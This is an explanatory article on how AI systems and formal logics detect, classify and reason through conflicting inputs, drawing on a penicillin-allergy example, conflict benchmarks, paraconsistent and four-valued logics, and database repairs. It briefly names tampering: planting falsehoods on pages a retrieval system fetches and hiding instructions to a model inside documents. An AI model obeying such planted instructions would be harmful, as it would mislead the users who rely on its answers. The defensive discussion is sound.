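# How AI systems should handle contradictory, outdated and corrupted inputs

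## What a conflict between inputs is, and why it is not always an error

Artificial intelligence systems often receive inputs that disagree. A customer-service program may find two return policies on one company's website, a robot's two distance sensors may give different readings, and a hospital record may list an allergy that a later test rules out. For decades, logicians and database researchers have studied how a system should handle such disagreements, which they call inconsistencies. Researchers who work on language models, the programs behind chatbots, study the same question and call the disagreements knowledge conflicts.

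Inputs conflict when they cannot all be true, or when they seem that way at first. Many conflicts disappear on a closer reading. A source is anything that supplies a claim, whether a document, a database, a sensor, a person, or what a language model remembers from training. Sources often conflict even on plain matters of fact. *Conflicts in Texts*, a survey by Liu and Roth (2025), cites a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions put to Google return conflicting evidence.

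### Where conflicts sit

A language model draws on two sources of information. Its trained memory is what it learned from text during training, and it stays fixed in the model's numerical parameters afterwards. Its context is everything it receives when someone asks a question, including the question itself, the earlier conversation and any accompanying documents. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents at the time of the question and adds them to the context for the model to answer from. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts conflicts by which source the conflicting claims come from, and later papers still use this division.

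A document can conflict with a model's trained memory. In Liu and Roth's example, a user asks who runs Amazon Web Services. A fetched document names Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024, but the model's memory contains the name of Andy Jassy, an earlier chief executive. Xu and colleagues give two main causes of these conflicts: either the training data is out of date, or somebody has put false information into the documents or the conversation. The model should rely on the document in the first case and on its memory in the second, so no blanket rule of trusting one over the other can be right. RAG doesn't remove the problem, because it adds fresh documents without changing the parameters, which still encode the old answer.

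Documents can also conflict with each other. This is the most familiar kind of conflict, and it now occurs in AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. An agent may keep notes about its user and also follow a file of written procedures. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) classifies a clash between the two as a conflict within the context, made harder because both have equal authority.

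The third place where inputs can conflict is the model's trained memory. A user may word the same question in two ways and get two different answers. This can result from contradictory training texts, randomness in how the model picks its words, or an engineer's attempt to edit a single fact in the parameters. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) produced such conflicts on purpose. They trained four small language models further on made-up biographies of 2,000 people, half of whom had two biographies that differed in one fact, such as the person's university. For comparison, they trained twin models on the same people without the second versions. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, both twins narrowed steadily towards one answer through the middle layers. They diverged only at layer 40, close to the end, where the twin trained on clean data grew more certain and the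 other began to spread its probability over rival answers. The other three models showed the same pattern. Such conflicts are hard to handle from outside the model because there are no separate documents or dates to compare.

### A patient record that contradicts itself

The patient and figures in this example are invented. In 2009 a doctor wrote in a letter that the patient was allergic to penicillin. Such letters are right 70% of the time. In 2015 someone copied the statement from the letter into a hospital summary. In 2023 the patient took a type of allergy test that is right 95% of the time, and the result was "not allergic". Without the information in the record, an allergy is as likely as not. A doctor must now choose an antibiotic with the help of an AI system that reads the record.

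Each percentage is a source's reliability, meaning the probability that the source is right about a given kind of question. A simple count of the sources gives two to one in favour of the allergy, but the 2015 entry adds no evidence because its author copied it from the letter. Mistakes in either direction also matter, because penicillin could badly harm an allergic patient, and a patient who is not allergic could miss out on the best available drug for no reason.

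### Why early AI treated inconsistency as a fault

Much early AI stored its knowledge as sentences of logic and drew conclusions by the rules of classical logic. Under those rules, any sentence follows from a contradiction, a principle logicians call explosion or *ex falso quodlibet*. The proof takes three lines. Let A stand for "the patient is allergic to penicillin" and B for any other sentence, such as "the hospital is on the Moon".

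1. A and not-A. (The letter supplies the first half, the test the second.)
2. A or B. (This follows from the first half of line 1: if A is true, then "A or B" is true whatever B may be.)
3. B. (Line 2 requires at least one of A and B to be true, and the second half of line 1 rules out A.)

Each step looks harmless, and people make both kinds of inference every day. But B could be any statement, so the same three lines would also prove that the hospital is not on the Moon. A program that reasoned this way from the patient's file could prove that the patient has six kidneys, that penicillin is safe for the patient, and that it is deadly.

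*Inconsistency Tolerance* (Bertossi, Hunter and Schaub, 2004) describes a consensus among computer scientists that databases, knowledge bases and software specifications should contain no inconsistency, and that engineers should immediately remove any that appears. This traditional attitude was reasonable because all of these technologies are based on classical logic, where any statement follows from a single contradiction, which makes the conclusions worthless.

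Removing a contradiction requires choosing which statements to delete, and logic alone doesn't determine the choice. Bertossi and colleagues give an example with five statements, four of which clash when taken together. Deleting any one of the four restores consistency. Deleting all four avoids the choice but leaves only one statement. Similarly, deleting the test would make the patient's file consistent, and so would deleting the letter and the summary, but one of the resulting files would be wrong about the patient.

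Some logicians responded by designing paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. Plumer and Olson (2007), in *Reasoning from Conflicting Sources*, think this is an overreaction. They worked on the American law school admission test, where candidates read pairs of opposing passages. They noticed that if a question asked what can be inferred from two contradictory passages together, a candidate who knew classical logic could insist that every answer was correct. They propose keeping classical logic and changing the premises, for example by attaching each claim to its source. "The 2009 letter lists an allergy" and "the 2023 test found none" are both true and do not contradict each other. The contradiction arises only when a system drops the attributions and stores the bare claims as facts. I find this persuasive, but attribution only postpones the decision,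 because the doctor still needs to know whether the patient is allergic.

Language models do not work by proof rules, so a contradiction in their input does not lead them to assert everything. Instead, a model that handles a conflict badly can give fabricated, false or one-sided answers, among other results, according to *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A one-sided answer may be the hardest to catch, since it can read well and give the user no hint that the sources disagreed.

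### Inconsistency as a signal

Gabbay and Hunter (1991), in *Making inconsistency respectable*, opposed the policy of removing every inconsistency. They held that an inconsistency can be useful if the system has a suitable action to take when one appears. That action may be to remove the inconsistency or to keep it, depending on how it arose and what people use the data for. Hunter (2000), in *Reasoning with inconsistency in structured text*, notes that an inconsistency can, for example, warn of a problem, give the parties a basis for settling a dispute, or point to an interesting anomaly.

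Bertossi and colleagues retell the standard example, in which a taxpayer declares six children on one tax form and none on another. A database that enforced consistency would reject or overwrite one of the forms, destroying evidence of a possible fraud. Similarly, when several people draw up the requirements for a program, their early drafts contradict one another, and a rule that forces immediate agreement makes them settle questions arbitrarily before they have thought them through. Hunter and Nuseibeh (1995), in *Managing Inconsistent Specifications*, therefore propose rules of the form "inconsistency implies action", and they stress that the action need not remove the inconsistency. For the patient's file, a suitable rule might alert the doctor whenever an allergy entry and a test result disagree, without requiring anyone to delete the 2009 letter.

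Perlis reaches a similar position in *Sources of, and exploiting, inconsistency*, a mid-1990s paper that looks at everyday reasoning. Perlis argues that contradictions come up almost constantly, that people resolve most of them too quickly to notice, and that the ones they do detect are often the best guide to what to do next. In one example, you see what looks like your wife's car drive past, but you know hers is at the repair shop. The clash gives you a reason to check the licence plate, which is not hers. In another, a robot called Roberta has a lock's combination written on a piece of paper, but the lock will not open. She tries again in case she dialled badly, then begins to suspect the paper, then tries similar combinations.

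Perlis mainly criticizes an assumption made in nearly all formal work on belief change at the time, that new information is always accepted and old beliefs must be revised to fit it. Perlis calls this the recency prejudice. A reader who sees a report that the first planet, Mars, has a wobble in its orbit concludes that the reporter meant Mercury and does not revise the order of the planets. In the allergy case, the newest entry also comes from the most reliable source, so it is easy to think the entry should be trusted for its date when the reason is its source's 95% reliability.

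Perlis thinks a system cannot avoid the problem by holding each new claim in a waiting area until it passes a check. The check has to use the old beliefs, and the new claim may be evidence against those, so they would have to be held back too. The system also learns that a claim needs checking only by noticing the contradiction. Perlis supports the argument with everyday examples rather than an experiment or an algorithm, and concedes that if contradictions occur throughout a body of beliefs, a reasoner has nothing reliable left to resolve them with. The approach therefore suits a mostly sound record with a few contradictions in it.

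### Innocent causes and guilty ones

Inputs can conflict without either being wrong, often because the world has changed. Perlis distinguishes an old belief that was always wrong from one that was true and no longer is. A patient may have had an allergy in 2009 and lost it by 2023, in which case a 2009 letter recording the allergy and a 2023 test finding none are both correct.

Other conflicts arise because the same word or name can refer to different things. One page gives George Washington's year of birth as 1732 and another gives 1907, because the second is about a jazz trombonist of the same name. The first COVID-19 vaccine that "our government" authorised depends on which country the person asking is from. Two claims may also differ only in how specific they are. If one doctor diagnoses a broad syndrome and another names a germ that causes it, neither is mistaken. Some disagreements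 are real disputes about values. Yang and colleagues give the example of whether social media companies should verify their users' identities, on which some writers put safety first and others privacy.

Yang and colleagues' collection of 5,781 test items includes three kinds of conflict in which no source has to be wrong: ambiguity, difference in detail, and difference in perspective. These make up slightly more than half of the items. The researchers chose that mix, so it is not an estimate of how often such conflicts occur in practice, but a system that always treated only one source as correct would mishandle all of these conflicts.

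Other causes do make an input untrustworthy. People mishear, miscopy and misremember. A stored record can be damaged, like Roberta's slip of paper in the rain. A partisan news outlet can leave a false impression without printing a false sentence, by choosing which facts to stress. Someone may also tamper with the inputs, by planting falsehoods on web pages that a RAG system is likely to fetch or by hiding instructions to the model inside a document. The cause can't be identified from the inputs alone. A doctor's writing error in 2009, a faulty test in 2023 and an allergy that faded in between would all leave the same three entries in the file.

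### What a system can do about a conflict

The possible responses do not exclude one another, and a careful system might use several of them on one patient's file.

- It can find out what kind of conflict it has, since claims that only look incompatible need no winner.
- It can go on reasoning while the contradiction stands, and keep it from spoiling conclusions that have nothing to do with it.
- It can weigh the sources by how often each is right, and give a copy no weight beyond that of its original.
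- It can replace a claim that has gone out of date, together with whatever else depended on it.
- It can limit how far any corrupted or biased input is able to shift the answer.
- It can run a what-if analysis, which assumes each version of the facts in turn and compares what follows: which antibiotic is best if the patient is allergic, and which if not.
- It can suspend judgement and look for more evidence, such as a second allergy test.
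- It can report the disagreement to the person who has to decide, with the origin and date of each claim.

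## Detecting a conflict and finding out what kind it is

An AI system has to detect a conflict between its inputs and then work out why they disagree, because the right response depends on the cause. If two web pages differ because one is old, the system should answer from the newer page. If they differ because experts disagree, answering from only one of them would mislead the user. Language models can do both tasks, but they still make many mistakes.

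### From documents to conflicting claims

Two long documents may agree on fifty points and differ on one, so a system needs to compare them claim by claim. The procedure has five steps.

1. Split each input into claims that are short enough to be true or false on their own. "The Titanic left Southampton for New York on 10 April 1912" contains at least three: where the ship started, where it was going and when it left.
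2. Check that the claims concern the same thing, place and time. Two population figures for Cleveland conflict only if both are for the same Cleveland in the same year.
3. Compare the claims in pairs. Either a classifier (a small program trained for one sorting task) or a language model with suitable instructions labels each pair as agreeing, contradictory or unrelated.
4. Attach each claim's provenance, which is the record of where it came from, when somebody made it and what they copied it from.
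5. Name the kind of conflict, such as an outdated page or a difference of opinion.

The patient's file from the first section contains three claims: allergic (letter, 2009), allergic (summary, 2015) and not allergic (test, 2023). They concern the same patient and drug but different years. Comparing them in pairs shows that the test contradicts both the letter and the summary. Checking provenance reduces these two contradictions to one, because the summary's author copied the letter.

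*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) uses the first and third steps to check chatbot answers. The program splits an answer into claims, and for each claim a language model labels every source document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Earlier checking programs could accept a claim as soon as one document supported it, even if half the others contradicted it. Liu and colleagues also measure how lopsided a conflict is by dividing the number of contradicting documents by the number that either support or contradict the claim. For the claim that the patient is allergic, the result is 1/3 if the copied summary counts as a document and 1/2 if it does not. The formula counts copies as separate documents, so a system would have to remove them first.

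The researchers tested the labelling on 2,293 claims with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model. The model found 90% of the real conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. The researchers examined 50 errors by hand and attributed 28 to wrong or outdated labels in the test data. Half of the other 22 involved a document that contradicted itself, such as an article that first suggests cats can read human emotions and ends by denying it.

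*Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) points out that 20 documents make 190 pairs, too many to send to a language model one at a time while a user waits. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives every pair to a small classifier first and sends it on to a language model only if the classifier is less than 70% confident, which happened with about a quarter of the pairs. This cost 62% less than using the language model throughout, but accuracy fell from 95.1% to 90.8%. The patient's file has only three pairs, so the language model can check them all.

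Wang and colleagues check documents against what the model learned in training by asking it the same question with and without the fetched documents and comparing the answers. This check was right 81% of the time on 100 examples. When the answers differ, their system follows the documents, which is a mistake if somebody has corrupted them.

### False alarms

Detectors often report a conflict where there is none. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built an AI agent called CLAIRE, which takes a fact from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for anything that contradicts it. They ran it on 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of those as real contradictions, so nearly half of the alarms were false. (The 23 also imply that at least 3.3% of the facts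 in English Wikipedia contradict another one.)

CLAIRE and the simpler systems that Semnani and colleagues tested often confused people or places with the same name. CLAIRE also flagged rounded numbers, translated titles and facts from different years that had lost their dates as contradictions. It sometimes treated two people's differing beliefs as a contradiction, even though "Alice believes Earth is flat" and "Bob believes Earth is round" can both be true.

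Many small differences between numbers are real errors, so a detector shouldn't ignore them all. In 23% of the 331 genuine contradictions that researchers collected from Wikipedia, two numbers, often years, differed by exactly one. A detector has to determine whether a number is meant to be exact, which depends on what the number describes.

The first step of the procedure, splitting a text, can cause false alarms because it removes the context that would reconcile the text's claims. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for "When did Toyota first come?" that returned short extracts with different years, including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the years referred to different events in the company's history, such as the release of its first cars.

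In *TWIST*, Panda (2026) measured how context affects false alarms. Each of the 161 test items is a draft message, and a system must decide whether sending it would contradict what the recipient said in a long earlier conversation. Some drafts are harmless but look contradictory, for example because they openly acknowledge that the recipient has changed their mind. Anthropic's Claude correctly passed 50% of these drafts when it saw only the relevant excerpts and 92% when it saw the whole conversation. More context did not help GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which passed 42% with the excerpts and 37% with the whole conversation.

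The same test shows a trade-off between false alarms and misses. Systems that fetched their own excerpts caught 76–97% of the real contradictions, depending on the language model, but also flagged 16–43% of the harmless look-alikes. A product from Panda's own company, MindTwin, flagged only 2% of the look-alikes but caught only 42% of the contradictions. The better balance depends on the use. A missed allergy conflict could kill the patient, so a hospital should tolerate a fair number of false alarms, though not so many that doctors start to ignore them.

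### Misses

Some conflicts appear only when a system reads several texts together. In an example from Gokul and colleagues, one document describes a family that always goes somewhere tropical for its winter holiday, a second describes the same family skiing every winter, and a third states that the family takes only one holiday a year. Any two of these documents are compatible, so a pairwise check will miss the conflict, and checking every group of three among 20 documents would take 1,140 comparisons. Such conflicts are also debatable, since the family might ski near home. Two people who reviewed 40 supposed conflicts of this kind, all written by a language model, saw a conflict in only 17.

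The older models in this study tended to underreport conflicts. The best of them, Claude 3 Sonnet, was right in 95% of the cases where it reported a conflict but found only 57% of the conflicts. All of the models did worst on documents that contradicted themselves, and none found even half of those conflicts. A system that only compares documents with each other would miss them.

A contradiction can also depend on a chain of reasoning. *MAGIC* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025) contains 1,080 pairs of conflicting passages, many of which require the reader to combine facts. For example, one set of facts places Novo Jardim in the Brazilian state of Tocantins. The other places it in Mato Grosso and lists Mato Grosso as a neighbour of Tocantins. Five models, all from 2024 or earlier, detected 65% of the conflicts on average but correctly located only 41%. A doctor told only that a long record contains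 a contradiction would still have to search for it.

Contradictions are even harder to detect in long documents. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared language models with a human reader on research papers about microbes and cancer. The reader had found 13 contradictions in the full papers, and no model found more than one of them. GPT-5 found five others that the reader had missed, but it also invented or misread two.

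This result is compatible with the 90% that Liu and colleagues report, because the tasks are different. Their program gives the model one claim and a few documents to compare it with, while a model reading a whole paper has to find which of the paper's many sentences to compare. People have the same trouble. In a small trial by Semnani and colleagues, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions with CLAIRE's help than with ordinary search tools. For now, it is sensible to have software flag possible conflicts and people confirm them.

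### The CONFLICTS benchmark

Once a system has found a disagreement, it has to work out what kind it is. Cattan and colleagues built CONFLICTS, the first benchmark for this skill. Its 458 search queries come from existing collections of questions that tend to bring up conflicting answers. Each query comes with about nine Google search results. Each result includes the passage of the page most relevant to the question and, where available, the page's date.

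Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled each query independently and then discussed any disagreements, and a third expert reviewed the outcome. To make the reading easier, the researchers also showed the annotators an answer that a language model had drawn from each search result, and told them to disregard any answers that looked invented. Some of the model's errors may still have influenced the labels.

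The annotators chose among five kinds, and for each kind the researchers defined a fitting response:

| Kind | Example | Fitting response | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? One page gives 10 April 1912, another April 1912. | Answer directly, without suggesting any doubt. | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? It depends on the city. | Combine the answers, and do not present them as a debate. | 115 |
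| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? Some pages recommend it, others warn against it. | Describe the disagreement and summarise each side neutrally. | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage? Pages give 35, 37 and 38. | Give the newest answer, and mention the older ones if useful. | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? One page gives 4 April 2017, another 30 May. | Ignore the false source and answer from reliable ones. | 5 |

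The hardest distinction is between complementary information and conflicting opinions. The annotators had to label answers complementary if one person could reasonably agree with all of them at once.

The researchers then gave several models the definitions, with one or two examples of each kind, and asked them to name the kind for every query. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 65.3% of the time, and the worst, Qwen 2.5 72B, 53.1%. Always answering "no conflict" would be right 35% of the time.

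### How much it helps to know the kind

Cattan and colleagues also asked the models to answer the queries, and another model graded whether each answer suited the kind of conflict. With a plain prompt, 59–68% of answers did, depending on the model. Telling the models the correct kind of conflict raised this share by an average of 24 percentage points. Having each model name the kind itself before answering raised it by 9 points.

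Almost all of the second gain comes from queries with conflicting opinions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, named the kind of conflict before answering, its share of fitting responses on these queries rose from 36.2% to 73.3%. With the plain prompt, it had often presented only one side of a debate or heavily favoured one. Naming the kind first made no difference on complementary information and raised the share for outdated and false information, counted together, by less than two percentage points. On queries without a conflict, the share fell from 78.4% to 74.7%, presumably because the model sometimes reported a conflict that wasn't there.

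The models improved in how they presented answers, but not in how often they got them right. On queries with a single correct answer, the same model included that answer 90.8% of the time with the plain prompt and 89.9% when it was given the kind of conflict. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched people's on 89 of 100 examples, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact percentages.

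ConflictRAG gives some evidence that classification can also make answers more accurate. When Wang and colleagues switched off their system's classification step, the system treated every conflict as a factual error by one side, and the share of correct answers fell from 71.4% to 63.5%. The test used 500 questions, most with conflicts that a language model had inserted into the documents.

### Later results

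Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the classification test in October 2026 for *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* On 406 of the 458 queries, the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right kind of conflict 70.0% of the time, against 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Letting the newer model reason for longer lowered its score to 66.7%. On all 458 queries, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60.7%, below the published 65.3%, perhaps because Google had changed the model since then.

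They also tested 11 decision models, which are cheaper and return a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text. These models identified the right kind for 50–67% of queries. Breaking the choice into five yes-or-no questions lowered the accuracy of all 11. In the case that Khatri and colleagues examined closely, the drop came from the question "could all the answers be correct?", because the model answered yes for matters of opinion almost as readily as for complementary information.

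Two of their other findings matter for records like the patient's. First, removing every publication date from the search results made no measurable difference to accuracy. The models seem to recognise outdated pages from their content, including words such as "former" and "as of", but a medical file may contain dates without such words. Second, models often miss a single false source. The researchers changed the answer in one search result for each of 96 queries whose results had agreed. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52% of these altered sets as misinformation and 28% as having no conflict.

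Naming the kind of conflict in the prompt helped less than in the original study. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded in the way that suited the conflict in 87.9% of its answers when the prompt didn't name a kind, 91.6% when it named the kind the model had predicted, and 95.3% when it named the correct kind. The grader was more lenient this time, which left less room for improvement. When Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same answers, naming the correct kind still helped, but naming the predicted kind did not. Part of the gain probably comes from telling the model how to respond, because the prompt that named the kind also described the suitable response, and the grader checked for that response. The evidence that a correct label helps is therefore fairly strong, but it is less certain that a model's own guess helps, except perhaps on matters of opinion.

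### Kinds that the scheme leaves out

Cattan and colleagues take their scheme to be comprehensive because the annotators never used the "other" label available to them. The scheme may be comprehensive for search results, but the queries came from collections that other researchers had built around changing facts, ambiguous questions and disputed topics, so it is unsurprising that its categories covered the conflicts found. Search engines also try to keep false pages out of their top results, and the five examples of misinformation are too few to show how well a model handles it.

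The misinformation category includes both honest mistakes and deliberate falsehoods. In the *Prison Break* example, another search result gives 30 May as the date of the season's last episode, so whoever wrote the false page probably confused two dates. A page that somebody had altered on purpose would get the same label, even though tampering is a reason to doubt everything else from that source.

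The scheme has no category for systematic bias either. A thermometer might always read two degrees too high, but one disagreement with another thermometer can't reveal this. If all the sources share a bias, they agree with each other and the label is "no conflict". The scheme covers only disagreements between documents, not those between a document and a model's trained memory. It also gives each query a single label, although a set of pages can be both outdated and disputed.

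Panda's scheme for conversations includes two kinds of conflict that would be useful elsewhere. In one, a speaker openly acknowledges a change of mind, so there is nothing left to resolve. In the other, signs suggest a change that nobody has confirmed. For example, "I miss Sweden sometimes" does not contradict an earlier promise never to move back to Europe, and a system would be wrong to treat it as a change of plan.

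### The kind of conflict in the patient's file

The first section gave three explanations that fit the entries in the patient's file equally well. The benchmark's scheme would treat these three, and a fourth, as follows.

- If the allergy has faded, the letter is outdated, and the patient is not allergic now.
- If the doctor made a mistake, the letter is misinformation, in the benchmark's sense of a false source, and the patient is not allergic.
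- If the test was wrong, its result is misinformation too, but the patient is allergic.
- If the doctor used "allergic" loosely for a side effect such as nausea, the letter and the test describe different things, and both can be right.

The first and second explanations both mean that the patient is not allergic, although they have different labels. The third means that the patient is allergic, but it has the same label as the second, so a system that named the kind of conflict correctly might still not help the doctor choose an antibiotic.

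The fourteen years between the letter and the test don't show that the letter is outdated, because the dates would be the same under all four explanations. The sources' error rates are more informative. Such letters are wrong 30% of the time and such tests 5%, so the letter is more likely to be mistaken than the test. But the record doesn't include the probability that an allergy would fade in that time, or what the doctor meant by "allergy".

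It is better for a system to keep a probability for each kind of conflict, because picking one label would hide this uncertainty. Khatri and colleagues' tests with altered search results support this. Most of the decision models failed to rank misinformation first for most of the altered sets. Yet 10 of the 11 gave a randomly chosen altered set a higher probability of misinformation than a randomly chosen clean one at least 75% of the time. For the patient's file, the system could usefully report that the letter and the test disagree, that the summary is only a copy, and that either the patient has changed or one of the two entries is wrong or loosely worded.

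## Reasoning on while a contradiction stands

Finding out why two inputs conflict may take days, and a system often has to answer other questions in the meantime. If the patient needs a blood transfusion tonight, the hospital's program should be able to report the blood group before anyone settles the penicillin question. Under classical logic, explosion would let the program prove any blood group, so it needs a paraconsistent way of reasoning.

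Scientists have long reasoned this way. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, electrons circle the nucleus without giving off energy. The model also relied on Maxwell's equations, under which a circling electron must give off energy. Yet nobody used this contradiction to infer whatever they liked about electrons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* concludes that the reasoning behind the model, whatever its exact rules, must have been paraconsistent.

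A computer needs explicit rules for reasoning with contradictory data. It can record what its sources have told it instead of what is true, accept only the conclusions that every consistent version of the data supports, or restrict the order of steps in a proof. Each method gives up something that classical logic offers.

### Four values instead of two

The philosopher Nuel Belnap designed a logic for computers that answer questions from several sources, and published it in *A Useful Four-Valued Logic* (1977). Belnap wanted to stop minor inconsistencies in the data from leading the machine to irrelevant conclusions. The procedure is simple, as TU Dresden's *Inconsistency Handling*, a set of lecture slides, describes it. When a source asserts a claim, the computer marks the claim "told true". When a source denies it, the computer marks it "told false". A claim can have either mark, both or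 neither, which gives four values:

| Value | Marks | Example from the patient's file |
|---|---|---|
| True | Told true only | The patient's blood group is O. |
| False | Told false only | The patient's blood group is A. |
| Both | Told true and told false | The patient is allergic to penicillin. |
| Neither | None | The patient is left-handed. |

The values of longer sentences follow from the marks on their parts. "Not X" swaps the marks on X, so true becomes false, false becomes true, and the other two values stay as they are. "X and Y" gets a told-true mark if both parts have one, and a told-false mark if at least one part does. "X or Y" works the other way round: one told-true part is enough for a told-true mark, but a told-false mark requires two told-false parts. Working through every combination gives these tables:

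| X and Y | Y true | Y false | Y both | Y neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X true | True | False | Both | Neither |
| X false | False | False | False | False |
| X both | Both | False | Both | False |
| X neither | Neither | False | False | Neither |

| X or Y | Y true | Y false | Y both | Y neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X true | True | True | True | True |
| X false | True | False | Both | Neither |
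| X both | True | Both | Both | True |
| X neither | True | Neither | True | Neither |

In this logic, a conclusion follows only if it has a told-true mark whenever all the premises have one. "The patient is allergic" and "the patient is not allergic" both have the mark, but "the hospital is on the Moon" does not, so it doesn't follow from them. The blood group stays plainly true, and the program can report it tonight.

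Some entries in the tables look odd. "The patient is allergic and left-handed" comes out false when the sources disagree about the allergy and the file contains nothing about handedness. Ponse and van der Zwaag (2007), in *Belnap's logic and conditional composition*, explain that denying the allergy is enough to deny the whole statement, while asserting the allergy is not enough to assert it, because nothing in the file supports the other half. Similarly, "the patient is allergic or left-handed" comes out true. A doctor who saw only these answers would not learn that the sources disagree about the allergy, so a program should also show the value of each part.

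The logic also loses a useful inference called disjunctive syllogism, which goes from "X or Y" and "not X" to Y. For example, if a nurse knows that a patient takes a tablet either in the morning or in the evening, and that it isn't in the morning, the nurse concludes that it is in the evening. This is safe unless the sources disagree about the morning, but a rule of logic has to work in every case. The last step of the proof of explosion is a disjunctive syllogism, so Belnap's logic cannot keep the rule.

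A related logic, LP, which has the values true, false and both, even loses *modus ponens*, the step from "if X then Y" and X to Y. In LP, "if X then Y" means "not X, or Y". Suppose that "the patient is allergic" has the value "both" and "the patient wears an alert bracelet" is only false. "If the patient is allergic, the patient wears an alert bracelet" then has the value "both", because "the patient is not allergic" does. The two premises are acceptable in LP, but the conclusion is not. Logicians can repair this by adding a different kind of "if".

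Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered, recover many of the lost inferences. They allow disjunctive syllogism by default but withdraw a conclusion if further reasoning reveals a contradiction in the claims behind it. The nurse's conclusion about the tablet would stand, but a similar one that depended on the allergy would not. The drawback is that any conclusion may later be withdrawn, even without new information.

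Belnap's four values also don't record how many sources there are or how good they are. This does no harm with the 2015 summary, which is a copy and so adds no new mark. But the allergy would still have the value "both" if ten more tests found none. Four values are also too few when such computers report to one another. If one hospital's program reports "true" and another's reports "both", a central program that records only "both" loses information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values*, the central program needs 16 values, one for each combination of the original four.

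### Keeping what every consistent version supports

A system can also keep classical logic and apply it only to consistent parts of the data. The procedure has three steps.

1. Find every maximal consistent subset of the claims. This is a set that contains no contradiction but would contain one if the system added any of the claims left out.
2. Draw conclusions from each subset by classical logic.
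3. Accept only the conclusions that follow from all of them.

Suppose, for this example only, that the 2009 letter and the 2023 test report also record that the patient has asthma, and that the program stores each document as a single claim. A laboratory report gives the blood group as O. There are two maximal consistent subsets. One contains the letter, the summary and the laboratory report, and the other contains the test report and the laboratory report.

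| Conclusion | Letter, summary and laboratory report | Test report and laboratory report | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic to penicillin | Follows | Does not follow | No |
| Not allergic to penicillin | Does not follow | Follows | No |
| Has asthma | Follows, from the letter | Follows, from the test report | Yes |
| Blood group O | Follows | Follows | Yes |

Hunter and Nuseibeh distinguish three levels of confidence in such conclusions. The blood group is a free inference, because it comes from a document that is not involved in any contradiction. The asthma is a universal inference, because every subset supports it, though not through the same documents. The allergy is only an existential inference, meaning that at least one subset supports it. In 1970, Rescher and Manor proposed a more permissive method that accepts whatever follows from at least one subset. It would accept both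 "allergic" and "not allergic", but would not join them into one contradictory statement. Accepting both is of little use to a doctor deciding what to prescribe.

Databases use a version of the same idea. A database has rules, such as "each patient has one penicillin status", and a repair is a version of the data that obeys the rules and differs from the original as little as possible. If a patient has one row that lists an allergy and another that lists none, there are two repairs, each leaving out one row. The database returns only the answers that hold in every repair, and it can keep both rows in its files.

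This caution can be dangerous if nobody explains it to the user. Suppose a pharmacist asks for a list of all patients with a penicillin allergy. The list omits this patient because one of the repairs doesn't include the allergy. A pharmacist who assumed the list was complete might supply penicillin. A safer program would also return a second list of patients whose allergy status is in dispute.

Reasoning over every repair can take a lot of computation, because the number of repairs doubles with each independent conflict between two rows. Ten patients with conflicting rows give 1,024 repairs, and thirty give more than a billion. Often the program doesn't need to build them. To find one patient's status, it can check whether all of that patient's rows agree. But for some questions that link several disputed rows in different tables, deciding whether an answer holds in every repair is coNP-complete,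 which means that nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast on every large database. If the claims can use full first-order logic, no algorithm can always determine whether they are consistent, so the first step may be impossible.

The results also depend on how the system splits documents into claims. If the program had stored the asthma separately from the allergy, the asthma would have been a free inference. If it stored a long letter as a single claim, one disputed detail would put the whole letter in doubt. But splitting text too finely can remove the context that reconciles two claims, as in the Toyota search in the previous section.

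### Quasi-classical logic

Hunter and Nuseibeh wanted a logic for software designers whose plans contradict one another. They objected to some paraconsistent logics because small changes in wording alter which conclusions follow. In one of these logics, Y follows from "if not X then Y" and "not X", but not from "X or Y" and "not X", although "if not X then Y" and "X or Y" are equivalent in classical logic. Their quasi-classical logic accepts both inferences.

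1. Give every claim a label that identifies it, and keep a record of who made it and when.
2. Rewrite each claim as one or more simple statements joined by "and", each of which lists alternatives joined by "or". For example, "if the patient is allergic, avoid penicillin" becomes "the patient is not allergic, or avoid penicillin".
3. Combine statements by cancelling opposites. "X or Y" and "not X" give Y, and the label on Y lists the labels of both statements.
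4. At the very end, and only then, add an alternative with "or" if the question requires it.

The last restriction prevents explosion. A proof can still go from "the patient is allergic" to "the patient is allergic or the hospital is on the Moon", as in the first section, but it can't go on to conclude "the hospital is on the Moon".

In Hunter and Nuseibeh's example, one designer of a bank's computer system specifies that each cashier has exactly one terminal, and another specifies exactly two. The specifications contradict each other, but both imply that each cashier has at least one terminal. The designers can therefore carry on with any work that relies only on that.

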